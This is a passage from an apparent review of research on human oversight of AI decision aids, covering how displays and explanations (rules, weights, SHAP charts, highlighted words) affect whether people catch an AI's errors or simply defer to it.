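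One way to avoid circular reasoning is to count the steps a task requires. Wilson and colleagues set the difficulty of their questions beforehand, based on the number and type of steps each required and how far apart the relevant items were. For the gap in the bank account, someone could list the subtractions and comparisons a table requires, weigh them against the visual search a graph requires, and predict which format would work better before testing anyone.

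Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, made a prediction of this sort. Their 186 participants learned to classify simulated vehicles approaching a military checkpoint as hostile or not, using one of three aids that always gave the same answers:

- a short decision tree, which asked up to three yes-or-no questions and could stop after any of them;
- a full decision tree, which always asked all three;
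- a table listing all eight combinations of answers.

The researchers counted four fixed elements in the short tree and eight each in the full tree and the table, and predicted that people would apply the short tree more accurately. The results matched the prediction, with errors in about 10% of trials with the short tree and about 13% with each of the other aids. The researchers say that cognitive fit theory treats classifying a particular vehicle as a symbolic question, which should suit a table. But the table led to no fewer errors than the full tree, and more than the short tree. Almost none of the participants had military experience, so trained soldiers might respond differently.

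*Fighting information overload* (2024) proposes a more general model for predicting fit, with two mechanisms. Perceptual efficiency is, roughly, how easily a person can pick out the information she needs by looking. Cognitive externalisation means that the display does some of the work she would otherwise do in her head. For example, an air traffic controller who wants to know whether two aircraft will come too close would have to work out both paths from a list of positions, speeds and headings. A map could show her the paths directly, and a bright mark at the point of conflict would be easy to spot.

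The researchers demonstrated the model in two experiments with an air traffic control scenario, and they present it as a tool for predicting when fit will occur. They connect it to oversight because a person working with an autonomous system needs to anticipate when the system will go wrong. The two mechanisms are more informative than the labels "spatial" and "symbolic" because a designer can ask what a display makes visible and which calculations it removes. The hardest test of the model would be for a different team to use it to rank several unfamiliar displays, publish the ranking, and then measure how people perform.

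### From finding an answer to judging one

In the experiments with graphs and tables, people had to find an answer using a display that contained everything they needed. An overseer already has an answer and must decide whether it is right. To apply the theory to oversight, a designer must first specify which question the display should help the overseer answer.

A display can fit the task of understanding the AI without fitting the task of checking it. If the loan officer with the €12,000 application wants to know which factor counted most in the AI's recommendation, a bar chart of the points for debt, late payment and income would suit her question very well. If she wants to know whether the applicant is likely to repay, the same chart would be little help, however easy it is to read, because it shows only what drove the recommendation.

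The theory also needs a different measure of success, because speed and average accuracy can hide a rise in overreliance. The map experiment suggests how this could happen. If a clear, well-matched chart led the loan officer to form a quick impression and skip the details, she would approve sound recommendations faster but might miss unsound ones that a closer reading would have caught.

An AI's answer may also change how the officer sees the case. In Vessey and Galletta's bank-account experiment, students formed their mental representations more from the display than from the task. If the same is true of overseers, a screen that shows "refuse" above a list of reasons may lead the officer to think about the application in the AI's terms. The experiment didn't test this, because its displays showed only data, with no proposed answer.

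Once a designer has divided the checking into smaller questions, the original distinction can again help in choosing a display for each one. The officer needs exact values to find out whether the AI used the wrong income figure, so a table could set the figures the AI used beside those on the applicant's payslips. She needs to see a relationship to find out whether the applicant is unlike the borrowers in the bank's records, so a graph could plot the applicant among those borrowers by income and debt. She could use either display before seeing the AI's recommendation.

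## When do explanations help people catch an AI's errors?

On average, explanations add little once people already have the AI's recommendation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). People who received a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions than people who worked without AI (comparisons covering 4,589 participants), but only slightly better decisions than people who received the recommendation alone (comparisons covering 7,706 participants). Experiments at greater risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller still. The kind of explanation made no significant difference overall, though some formats may still suit particular tasks better.

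People can become slightly more accurate just by deferring to the AI more often, so a small gain in accuracy doesn't show that they caught more errors. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 user experiments. Most of the experiments on acceptance found that explanations made people more willing to take the AI's advice. Only a few tested whether people recognised wrong advice, and their results were mixed. The findings on task performance also conflicted. Most of the experiments took place online, and many used a mock-up in place of a working AI.

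### Right outputs and wrong outputs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier studies that looked at right and wrong AI outputs separately. In experiments where people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations seemed to make people accept more of both the right and the wrong outputs, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it. In experiments where the AI was much more accurate than people, explanations sometimes raised accuracy, but people could have improved about as much by accepting every output.

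More recent work has also found little effect. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how often people followed the AI when it was right with how often they followed it when it was wrong. A useful explanation should widen that gap, but neither written nor visual explanations changed it significantly.

But some explanations do reduce overreliance. In one of the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Across both experiments, people accepted the fewest wrong suggestions with a full explanation, more with a partial one, and the most with none. A reader who sees the reason for a spelling correction can often tell at once whether it is sound, which is not the case for many of the other tasks in this literature.

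### Making an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly predict that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They propose that explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, when someone has to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's argument may take as long as reading the passage.

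To test this, the researchers used mazes, whose difficulty they could control. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

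The first experiment had 340 participants. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 × 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 × 10). The highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes, where people could quickly find the exit themselves. In hard mazes (50 × 50), it reduced overreliance and also seemed to raise accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in medium mazes too, but it did not, so an explanation may have to save people a lot of effort before it reduces overreliance.

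Further experiments, with 731 participants in the whole series, changed the other parts of the calculation:

- **Effort of reading**: explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. A written route ("left, up, right, up") was harder to check than a highlighted one, because people had to trace it on the maze themselves.
- **Reward**: people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.
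- **Value**: people put a higher money value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

These results are evidence against the view that people accept wrong answers simply because of fixed mental biases. Bias or trust may still play a role, since the researchers deliberately removed features that tend to increase trust. For instance, they called the AI's answers "suggestions" and gave no figure for its accuracy.

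The mazes also suited explanations unusually well. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right, and one that crosses a wall proves the AI's reasoning wrong. The explanation of a loan refusal contains no such proof. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task by hand, and suggests that new ones may be needed.

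### When is an explanation worth reading?

A simple rule captures the trade-off. Suppose an overseer will accept the AI's output unless she finds something wrong with it. Reading the explanation pays if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* is the chance that the explanation exposes an error she would otherwise have missed, *L* is the cost of that error, and *c* is the cost of reading.

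In a hypothetical example, a bank's AI gets 10% of loan applications wrong, often because it misreads a payslip. A missed error costs the bank €500 on average, and a loan officer's time costs €1 a minute. The bank could give the officer either of two explanations.

| | Hard to check | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer sees | Points for each of 20 inputs | The income figure the AI used, next to the payslip it came from |
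| Chance of exposing an error | 5% | 40% |
| Expected saving per case | 0.10 × 0.05 × €500 = €2.50 | 0.10 × 0.40 × €500 = €20 |
| Cost of reading | 4 minutes = €4 | 30 seconds = €0.50 |
| Net result | Loss of €1.50 | Gain of €19.50 |

An officer who ignores the list of points is making a sensible decision, even though she will look careless when an error gets through. Telling her to read more attentively would cost the bank money. If a missed error cost more, say €1,000, reading the list would save €5 per case, just enough to justify the four minutes it takes.

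The more accurate the AI is, the less worthwhile it is to read its explanations. If each error costs €500, reading the list is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 16% of the time, and reading the payslip comparison only if it is wrong more than 0.25% of the time. If the AI erred once in 1,000 cases, the officer would have no good reason to read either explanation and would miss almost every remaining error. A bank that still wanted to catch those errors would need to make checking cheaper or direct her to the riskiest cases.

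Overseers also have less reason to read an explanation when someone else bears most of the cost of a missed error. Suppose the officer values her time as much as the bank does, but a missed error leads only to a mildly awkward conversation for her, which she counts as a €5 loss. Reading the payslip comparison is then worth 0.10 × 0.40 × €5 = €0.20 to her and takes €0.50 of her time, so she skips it, although reading it would gain the bank €19.50. The employees in Australia's Robodebt scheme had incentives of this kind because their targets rewarded volume.

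The rule leaves out the harm an explanation can do when it leads an overseer to drop a correct objection. In the earlier invented example, the overseer caught six of 20 wrong outputs without explanations and two with them. The net value of *q* was therefore −0.2, so the explanations let more errors through even if they took no time to read. A full calculation would also subtract the harm from any right outputs she rejected because of the explanations.

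### Easy and hard decisions

The maze experiments suggest that explanations help most when a task is hard. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite with a different kind of difficulty. Its 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer. For 97 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that answer, a common form of feature-based explanation.

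The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The 0.2 is the lowest share the most popular profession can have with five options. The difficulty is 0.2 if 84% of people choose the same profession and 0.6 if only 52% do. A biography counts as easy if most people agree on an answer, even a wrong one.

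To measure overreliance, Zhang and colleagues used 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. In a preliminary study, they had dropped any biography for which the most common human answer matched the AI's mistake, because a participant who made the same error on her own might have seemed to be following the AI. Each participant saw five of the 14 with AI advice, mixed with 14 other biographies that the AI had classified correctly.

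When the biographies were easy, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI. The researchers had expected no effect there, because people could make easy decisions without help. The benefit shrank and then vanished as difficulty increased, and explanations may have increased overreliance when the biographies were hardest. This possible harm is less certain than the benefit on easy biographies. Difficulty ranged only from 0.1 to 0.66, and many of the biographies were between 0.4 and 0.5.

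The two sets of results are compatible because a large maze and an ambiguous biography are hard for different reasons. A large maze takes more effort, but it has one clear answer, and the highlighted route shows a mistake as clearly as in a small one. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but several answers seem plausible. If the AI calls someone a physician and highlights "patients" and "hospital", a reader who already suspects that the person is a surgeon may notice that these words fit both jobs. A reader with no idea learns only that the words suggest a medical job. In the rule, *q* falls as the decision becomes more ambiguous.

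Many oversight decisions are hard in the way the biographies were. Zhang and colleagues point out that one medical image may be no more complex than another but have a much less obvious diagnosis. A radiologist would most like help with the unclear scans, but those are the scans where highlighted regions are least likely to show her that the AI is wrong.

However, the participants had little reason to check carefully. They earned a one-penny bonus for each correct answer, about what they made in four and a half seconds at their average pay of £8.06 an hour. People with more at stake might benefit more from the same highlights, though higher stakes can't add information that the highlights lack.

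The lead author's dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), describes a follow-up in which 34 people classified images while researchers recorded their brain activity to estimate mental workload. They again relied on the AI less appropriately when decisions were hard. Explanations made no significant difference, though there were signs they might help with easy images. In another experiment, 47 people made 50 decisions each with AI advice. As they went on, they accepted more of the wrong advice and decided faster, even when the researchers split the work into ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

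### Feeling informed and following bad advice

An explanation may help a person question an AI, but it may also make the AI look more competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. They asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each person judged 12 cars and could change each answer after seeing the AI's. Only 102 of them also saw an explanation of how much features of the car had counted towards the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that its accuracy fell from 98% to 50%.

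They counted helpful switches, in which a person replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one, and harmful switches, in which a person replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one. Across both groups, people made an average of 0.6 helpful and 1.0 harmful switches. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they held it for the outcome.

People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent, with a coefficient of 0.19. (A coefficient of zero would mean no link, and a negative one would mean that one measure fell as the other rose.) Perceived transparency was then linked to harmful switches in three ways:

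| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct link | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The direct link suggests that understanding the AI protected people from bad advice, but the other two links outweighed it. Perceived transparency also had a positive total link with helpful switches (0.174), though none of the separate paths was significant. People who found the AI transparent therefore followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

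The experiment is better evidence about feelings of transparency than about explanations, but the researchers randomized only who saw explanations, not who found the AI transparent. Someone who had followed the AI's advice several times may have rated it as more transparent afterwards to justify doing so. Explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039 with helpful ones, and in a sample of 200 neither is large enough to rule out chance. Multiplying the links in the chain also gives a very small effect, about 0.03 (0.19 × 0.173).

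Participants also rated the task as difficult, at 5.78 out of 7, so explanations were unlikely to help. And most workplaces would not keep using an AI that was wrong half the time.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

An AI's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is right. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied this with 136 people who identified birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. For some participants the explanation was a written description, and for others it was the three photographs that the AI treated as most similar. Each person saw 12 species, with right and wrong answers paired with right and wrong explanations.

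Spitzer and colleagues called an explanation correct if it matched the bird the AI had named, even if that was the wrong bird. A correct explanation of a wrong answer therefore supported the wrong species. An incorrect explanation contradicted the AI's answer, for example by showing photographs of other species.

The researchers measured reliance in two ways: how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one, and how often people who started with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. Correct explanations made people more likely to switch to the AI's right answer (regression coefficient 1.209, *p* < 0.001) but less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong (−0.719, *p* = 0.001).

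The second effect is clearest among the 42 experienced birders who saw photographs. When the AI was wrong, they kept their right answers 57% of the time if the photographs contradicted it, but 29% of the time if the photographs all supported it. Written descriptions did not show this pattern. The results for less experienced birders are harder to interpret, because Spitzer and colleagues report in one place that correct explanations increased these birders' useful switching and in another that they reduced it.

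Contradictory photographs probably helped because they signaled that something was wrong and sometimes showed the correct species. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler but showed three photographs of Tennessee warblers. Such contradictions also led experienced birders to reject correct answers, so an overseer can use them as a warning only if they are more common when the AI is wrong.

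Faulty explanations can do damage even when the person ends up with the right answer. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study with 160 participants, people who received correct advice with incorrect explanations picked up flawed ways of reasoning and did worse at the task once the AI was gone. Cabitza (2024) reports a related effect in logic puzzles, where misleading explanations influenced people so much that they didn't check whether the advice was right. The advice was right, so counting how often people accepted wrong answers would not have revealed the problem. Both findings should worry an organisation that depends on its overseers to notice when the AI gets worse, because they need their own skill to notice.

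### Can explanations reveal unfairness?

Overseers often have to look for discrimination as well as mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether explanations help with this, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*. An AI used online biographies to judge whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override it. The explanations highlighted job-related words for some participants and gender-related words for others.

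Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words were about gender. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others, and neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than they were without one. De-Arteaga says the explanations didn't lead to fairer decisions either.

The highlights changed how suspicious people were of the AI but didn't show them which answers were wrong. An AI that uses the word "she" may still be right that a particular woman is a teacher. Participants who saw job-related words often assumed the AI was free of gender bias, but a model can treat men and women differently through words that seem to be only about work. A company could therefore make a biased system look fair by choosing which words to highlight. To detect bias, an overseer would do better to compare the AI's error rates for men and women.

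### Why tests of understanding and trust mislead

Researchers often evaluate explanations without measuring decisions. Instead, they commonly ask people to predict what the AI will output for a given case, a test called forward simulation, or to say which explanation they trust or prefer.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked these substitutes against real decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four similar meals with known fat content or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The list could contain obvious mistakes, such as naming avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

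In the forward simulation test, which 183 people completed, participants saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision test, other participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. The preferences reversed between the two tests:

| | Explanation people trusted and preferred | Explanation that helped people recognise AI errors better |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Similar meals | Not tested |
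| Real decisions | List of ingredients | Similar meals |

People who took the simulation test preferred the similar meals, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the explanation that was better at helping people recognise errors. But that would have been luck, because people who made real decisions preferred the list, even though it helped them less.

Buçinca and colleagues think that forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's output, misleads because it forces them to study the explanation. Someone making a real decision about a meal is thinking about the meal and may barely glance at the explanation. Forward simulation also measures the wrong skill for oversight, since a loan officer who can predict every refusal may still not know which applicants would have repaid. Reinhard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with a lot of information about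 a model could simulate its behaviour but failed to spot its errors.

Misleading explanations can also raise trust ratings. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. High trust is a good sign only if the AI deserves it, which trust ratings don't measure.

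Watching people make real decisions is better, but how they are watched can also affect the result. Buçinca and colleagues asked some participants to think aloud while judging the meals, and concluded that this may have made them work harder than they would have in silence. A bank that tests an explanation by asking loan officers to talk through each case could therefore overestimate how carefully they would read it in their normal work.

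## Which formats make an explanation easier to use?

A loan officer could be shown the reason for a refusal as a set of weights, a rule, a bar chart or a sentence, and she might find one of these much easier to use than the others. Experiments that compare formats measure different kinds of success. Some test comprehension, by asking people to predict the AI's output or answer questions about a chart. Some measure confidence, including how informative or trustworthy people find an explanation. Others measure decision accuracy. Only decision accuracy bears directly on oversight, and these experiments can distinguish good judgement from obedience only if the AI is sometimes wrong.

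### Seven ways to read an explanation

The longest-running debate about format is whether to explain a decision with rules or weights. With weights, each input is multiplied by a number, and the sum decides the output. Rules often appear as a decision tree. Earlier comparisons of the two conflicted, as the experiments on graphs and tables had. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, suspected that researchers knew too little about how people use each format, so they began by watching 24 undergraduates.

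Each student worked with an AI that sorted either mushrooms or wines into two types. The researchers called these "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that nobody could use what they already knew about poisonous mushrooms or good wine. The students used both formats and thought aloud while doing two tasks. In one, they predicted the AI's answer. In the other, they changed a single attribute, by as little as possible, to make the AI give the opposite answer. The researchers identified seven strategies:

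| Task | Format | Strategy | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Approximate calculation | Multiplied the main values by their weights and added the results roughly |
| Predict | Weights | Feature attribution | Skipped the arithmetic and judged by whether each value looked high or low and which way it pushed |
| Predict | Rules | Traversal | Followed the tree from the top, comparing one value at a time with a cut-off |
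| Change | Weights | Inverse calculation | Worked out how far the total was from zero and divided by one weight |
| Change | Weights | Inverse feature attribution | Moved an influential attribute until the answer seemed likely to flip |
| Change | Rules | Threshold crossing | Pushed one attribute past a cut-off, usually at the top or bottom of the tree |
| Change | Either | Availability heuristic | Repeated a change they had made in an earlier case |

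Weights and decision trees caused different problems. One student using weights found the arithmetic too hard when the total was close to zero. Another, using a tree from memory, compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct cut-off, 0.72.

### Wine and mushrooms

The main experiment had 340 online participants and more than 27,000 trials. Each person made 40 predictions and 40 changes, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory. One group used rules, another used weights, and a hybrid group saw one or the other at random. Both kinds of explanation approximated a more complex model, and the researchers chose cases in which the explanations agreed with the model 90% of the time.

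On the mushrooms, people with the rules in front of them predicted the AI's answer 78.7% of the time, against 65.6% for people with weights. On the wines, people given weights did significantly better only when the explanation was hidden (72.3% against 63.9% for rules). With the explanation on screen, people using rules reached 74.8%, and the researchers report no significant difference between the formats. So weights helped on the wines because people remembered them better, which matters less to an overseer who can keep the explanation open.

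Changing the AI's answer was harder. On the wines, people given weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people given rules. The format made no significant difference on the mushrooms.

Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the shape of the data is part of the reason. With a weight, more of a feature always pushes the answer in the same direction, which is roughly true of the wines. The mushroom data are less linear. If small and large caps both pointed to Type 1 and medium caps to Type 2, for example, no single weight could express that, but a tree could with two cut-offs. However, the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, and two datasets are too few to separate the effect of tree size from that of data shape. Another 300 people failed a short comprehension test and did not take part, so the results describe only people who already understood the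 explanations.

### How CoXAM models the reader

Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person using an explanation, to explain the results. For each prediction, it calculates what the person can remember, how strongly what they remember supports an answer, and which strategy is worth the time.

CoXAM stores an explanation in memory as small, separate facts. With weights, each fact links one attribute to its weight. With rules, separate facts record which attribute a branching point tests, what its cut-off is, where each branch leads and which answer lies at the end. Every fact has an activation:

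activation = ln(sum of 1/√*t* over all past uses) − mismatches + random noise

Here *t* is the time since each use, and a mismatch is any difference between the fact and what the person is trying to recall. She remembers the fact if its activation is above a threshold. Suppose she has read a weight twice, 4 and 25 seconds ago. Leaving out the noise, its activation is ln(0.5 + 0.2) = −0.36. If she had read it only once, 25 seconds ago, it would be ln(0.2) = −1.61. With a threshold of −1, she would remember the weight only in the first case.

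This may explain why rules are hard to remember. Someone following a decision tree from memory has to recall each fact in a sequence, and forgetting one can stop them from finishing, but someone who forgets one of six weights can still use the other five.

The model then converts what the person has read or remembered into evidence, *e*. If *w* is a weight and *x* is the value of an attribute, the formulas are:

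- with weights: *e* = (sum of *w* × *x*) ÷ (sum of the sizes of *w* × *x*, ignoring minus signs)
- with rules: *e* = sum of the distances between *x* and the cut-off at each branching point on the path

With weights, *e* is 1 if every attribute points the same way and close to 0 if they cancel out. With rules, *e* is large if the values are far from the cut-offs. The published formulas give only the size of the evidence. Its direction comes from the sign of the total for weights, or from the answer at the end of the branch for rules.

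CoXAM assumes that the person accumulates this evidence, with random fluctuations, until she has enough to choose. Psychologists call this a drift-diffusion model and often use it to describe quick choices between two options. If *a* is the effort she puts in and *n* is the noise in her thinking, then approximately:

- chance of choosing the answer the evidence favours = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2*ae*/*n*²))
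- time spent weighing the evidence = (*a*/*e*) × tanh(*ae*/*n*²)

In the model, a person who makes more effort is slower but more accurate. The model also assumes that 5% of answers are random guesses. It adds one second for each item the person reads and two seconds for each explicit calculation.

Finally, the model chooses a strategy by its value:

value = chance of matching the AI's answer − γ × total time in seconds

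γ is how much accuracy the person would give up to save one second. A small neural network, trained by trial and error on other datasets, learns which strategy to use, how much effort to spend and which attributes to look at.

With weights, a person can also avoid exact figures. In the feature attribution strategy, CoXAM replaces each weight with a vague impression, represented by a bell curve. Its centre starts at +1 or −1, depending on which way the attribute pushes, and moves each time she learns the AI's actual answer:

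new centre = old centre + new variance × *x* × (AI's answer − expected answer)

The impression therefore improves with practice and doesn't depend on remembering numbers.

### One loan in both formats

The loan application from the beginning can show how the formats compare. It has debt payments at 40% of income, one late instalment and an income of €2,500 a month. Suppose the weights are 0.75 for each percentage point of debt, 15 for a late instalment and −4 for each €1,000 of income, and a positive total means refusal. The rule is to refuse if debt payments exceed 35% of income and there has been a late instalment. In the table, the evidence from the rule is calculated with 40% written as 0.40 and the cut-off for late instalments set at 0.5, halfway between none and one. The officer's effort is 2, her noise is 1 and γ is 0.01.

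| | Weights, fully calculated | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 30 + 15 − 10 = 35: refuse | 0.40 > 0.35 and 1 > 0.5: refuse |
| Evidence | 35 ÷ 55 = 0.64 | 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 |
| Chance of predicting "refuse", including random guesses | 91% | 88% |
| Weighing the evidence | 2.7 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Reading | 6 items = 6 seconds | 5 items = 5 seconds |
| Arithmetic | 5 steps = 10 seconds | None |
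| Value | 0.906 − 0.187 = 0.72 | 0.880 − 0.079 = 0.80 |

The weights give her a slightly better chance of predicting the AI, but the rule has the higher value because it saves almost 11 seconds. The full calculation is worthwhile only if a second is worth less to her than about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy. If she skipped the arithmetic and her impression were just as accurate, the weights would take 8.7 seconds and have a value of 0.82, slightly more than the rule.

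The example also shows two oddities in the formulas. If the officer forgot about income, the only factor in the applicant's favour, the evidence from the weights would rise from 0.64 to 1. Forgetting a factor would make her more confident in her answer, which may well be true of people. The formula for rules is harder to defend. If debt payments were 35.1% of income, the evidence would fall only from 0.55 to 0.501, even though the slightest misreading would now send her down the wrong branch.

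### What the model explains

CoXAM closely reproduced the groups' average accuracy when participants predicted the AI's answer (a correlation of 0.91), and did so less closely when they tried to change it (0.72). It generally matched individual answers better than simpler models did. However, the researchers had adjusted three of its settings for each participant using the same trials, so these results show that the model can describe people's behaviour. A harder test would be to predict how well people will do with a new explanation before anyone has used it.

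In the model's simulations of people using weights for the wines, the strategy of feature attribution predicted the AI's answer 73.3% of the time, while approximate calculation managed 48.1%, about the same as tossing a coin. For the mushrooms, calculation did better, with 62.7% against 52.8%. The researchers attribute this to the wines' larger numbers, which were harder to multiply mentally. Advising people how to read the numbers might therefore help them more than replacing the weights with rules.

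The simulations also suggest that rules did badly in the wine-changing task mainly because the tree was inaccurate. With the tree on screen, pushing an attribute past a cut-off flipped the tree's answer 61.3% of the time but the AI's answer only 33.2% of the time. People could follow the rule correctly and still fail because its cut-offs were in the wrong places. A clearer display would not fix this lack of faithfulness to the AI.

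These findings concern comprehension, and the experiments with meal photographs suggested that comprehension is a poor guide to how well people catch an AI's errors. The AI classified only 85% of test wines and 78% of test mushrooms correctly.

### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

Weights can also appear as charts, and the SHAP method comes with three. A bar chart shows each feature's weight as a separate bar. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the AI's average prediction to its prediction for this case. A force plot puts all the weights on one line, where they appear to push the prediction up or down.

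Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested SHAP feature importance charts on 546 people in two experiments. Each person used two of the charts to examine an AI's estimates of Boston house prices and answered nine questions about each chart. The questions covered which features mattered most, which raised or lowered the estimated price, and how their effects added up.

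In the first experiment, people did worst with the force plot. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant had about an 87% chance of answering a basic question correctly with a bar chart and 77% with a force plot. The difference appeared mainly in the first chart people saw and had mostly disappeared by the second. In the second experiment, the researchers moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right, where people might expect them, and rotated the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom. These changes didn't clearly improve results, though the force plot's disadvantage was less evident.

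Waterfall plots are designed to show how effects add up, but in the first experiment they were not significantly better than bar charts for answering questions about this. A typical participant's estimated chance of answering correctly was about 56% with a waterfall plot and 49% with a bar chart. Waterfall plots did slightly better than bar charts when people saw them second. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and work about as well.

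None of the charts prevented a more serious misunderstanding. SHAP divides up the existing prediction and does not show what changing a feature would do. Yet when asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% of participants thought the chart showed the answer. A loan officer who made the same mistake might tell an applicant that paying off some debt would change the AI's answer when it would not.

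The study also measured confidence. People found the force plot less informative than the bar chart, and those who found a chart more informative tended to answer more questions correctly. Confidence was therefore a reasonable guide to comprehension in this study, but participants did not have to make decisions with the charts.

### When following the AI is enough

Some older studies did measure decisions and reported much larger effects of format. Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, gave clinicians AI help in several forms. Showing a probability for each possible diagnosis improved their accuracy more than showing similar images. A list of probabilities nearly states the AI's answer, while similar images leave the clinician to work it out, so the more helpful format also made the AI's answer easier to follow. That is useful when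 the AI is right, but the study also found that faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience.

In a later study of skin lesions, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) found that explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the AI. But their diagnoses were no more accurate than when they saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation.

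A comparison of text and graphics also found large differences. In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) asked 375 people to rate the credibility of four statements from 1 to 100. A control group had no AI help. Five other groups received an explanation based on the AI's credibility estimate, the number of articles for and against the statement, and the reliability of the sources. An answer counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale.

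| Format | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 34.1% |
| Graphics | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Graphics and text | 49.6% |
| Graphics and audio | 55.3% |
| Audio | 55.6% |

Graphics alone were not significantly better than no help. The text and audio versions began with a sentence giving the AI's verdict, while the charts, as the researchers describe them, showed only the figures behind it. Some of the advantage of text and audio may therefore have come from including the verdict rather than from the format.

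The AI in this experiment was also never wrong, so accuracy measured how often people agreed with it. Accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth. An overseer who learned to trust a flawed AI as quickly would become worse at her job. The format made no significant difference to trust or engagement.

Medical students showed an even larger effect. In an experiment by Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, 271 prospective physicians decided whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, and 246 of them gave usable answers. Without an explanation they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The explanations raised this by very different amounts:

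| What the explanation showed | Correct answers | Average time | Median effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 49% | 73 seconds | 6 |
| How the AI works in general | 55% | 52 seconds | 5 |
| Changes that would alter the AI's answer | 65% | 50 seconds | 5 |
| Similar images | 68% | 60 seconds | 4 |
| Why the AI did not give the other answer | 81% | 39 seconds | 3 |
| Why the AI gave its answer (the relevant area of the image) | 87% | 35 seconds | 2 |

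The explanations people found easiest also led to the fastest and most accurate decisions, which suggests that format matters. But each student judged only one of the two images Herm had prepared for each kind of explanation, so an unusually easy image could have affected all the results for that kind. Students who did no better than chance on their own were also poorly placed to question the AI. Herm did not test whether they could notice its mistakes, and suspects that the most straightforward explanations encouraged overreliance.

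### Loan decisions with an unreliable AI

In a more recent experiment, Cau and Spano (2025, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. The AI was wrong about three of the eight. One group had no AI help, and another saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and its accuracy in earlier tests. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation (example-based, feature-based, rule-based or counterfactual). The counterfactual explanation showed three altered applications that the AI would have decided the other way.

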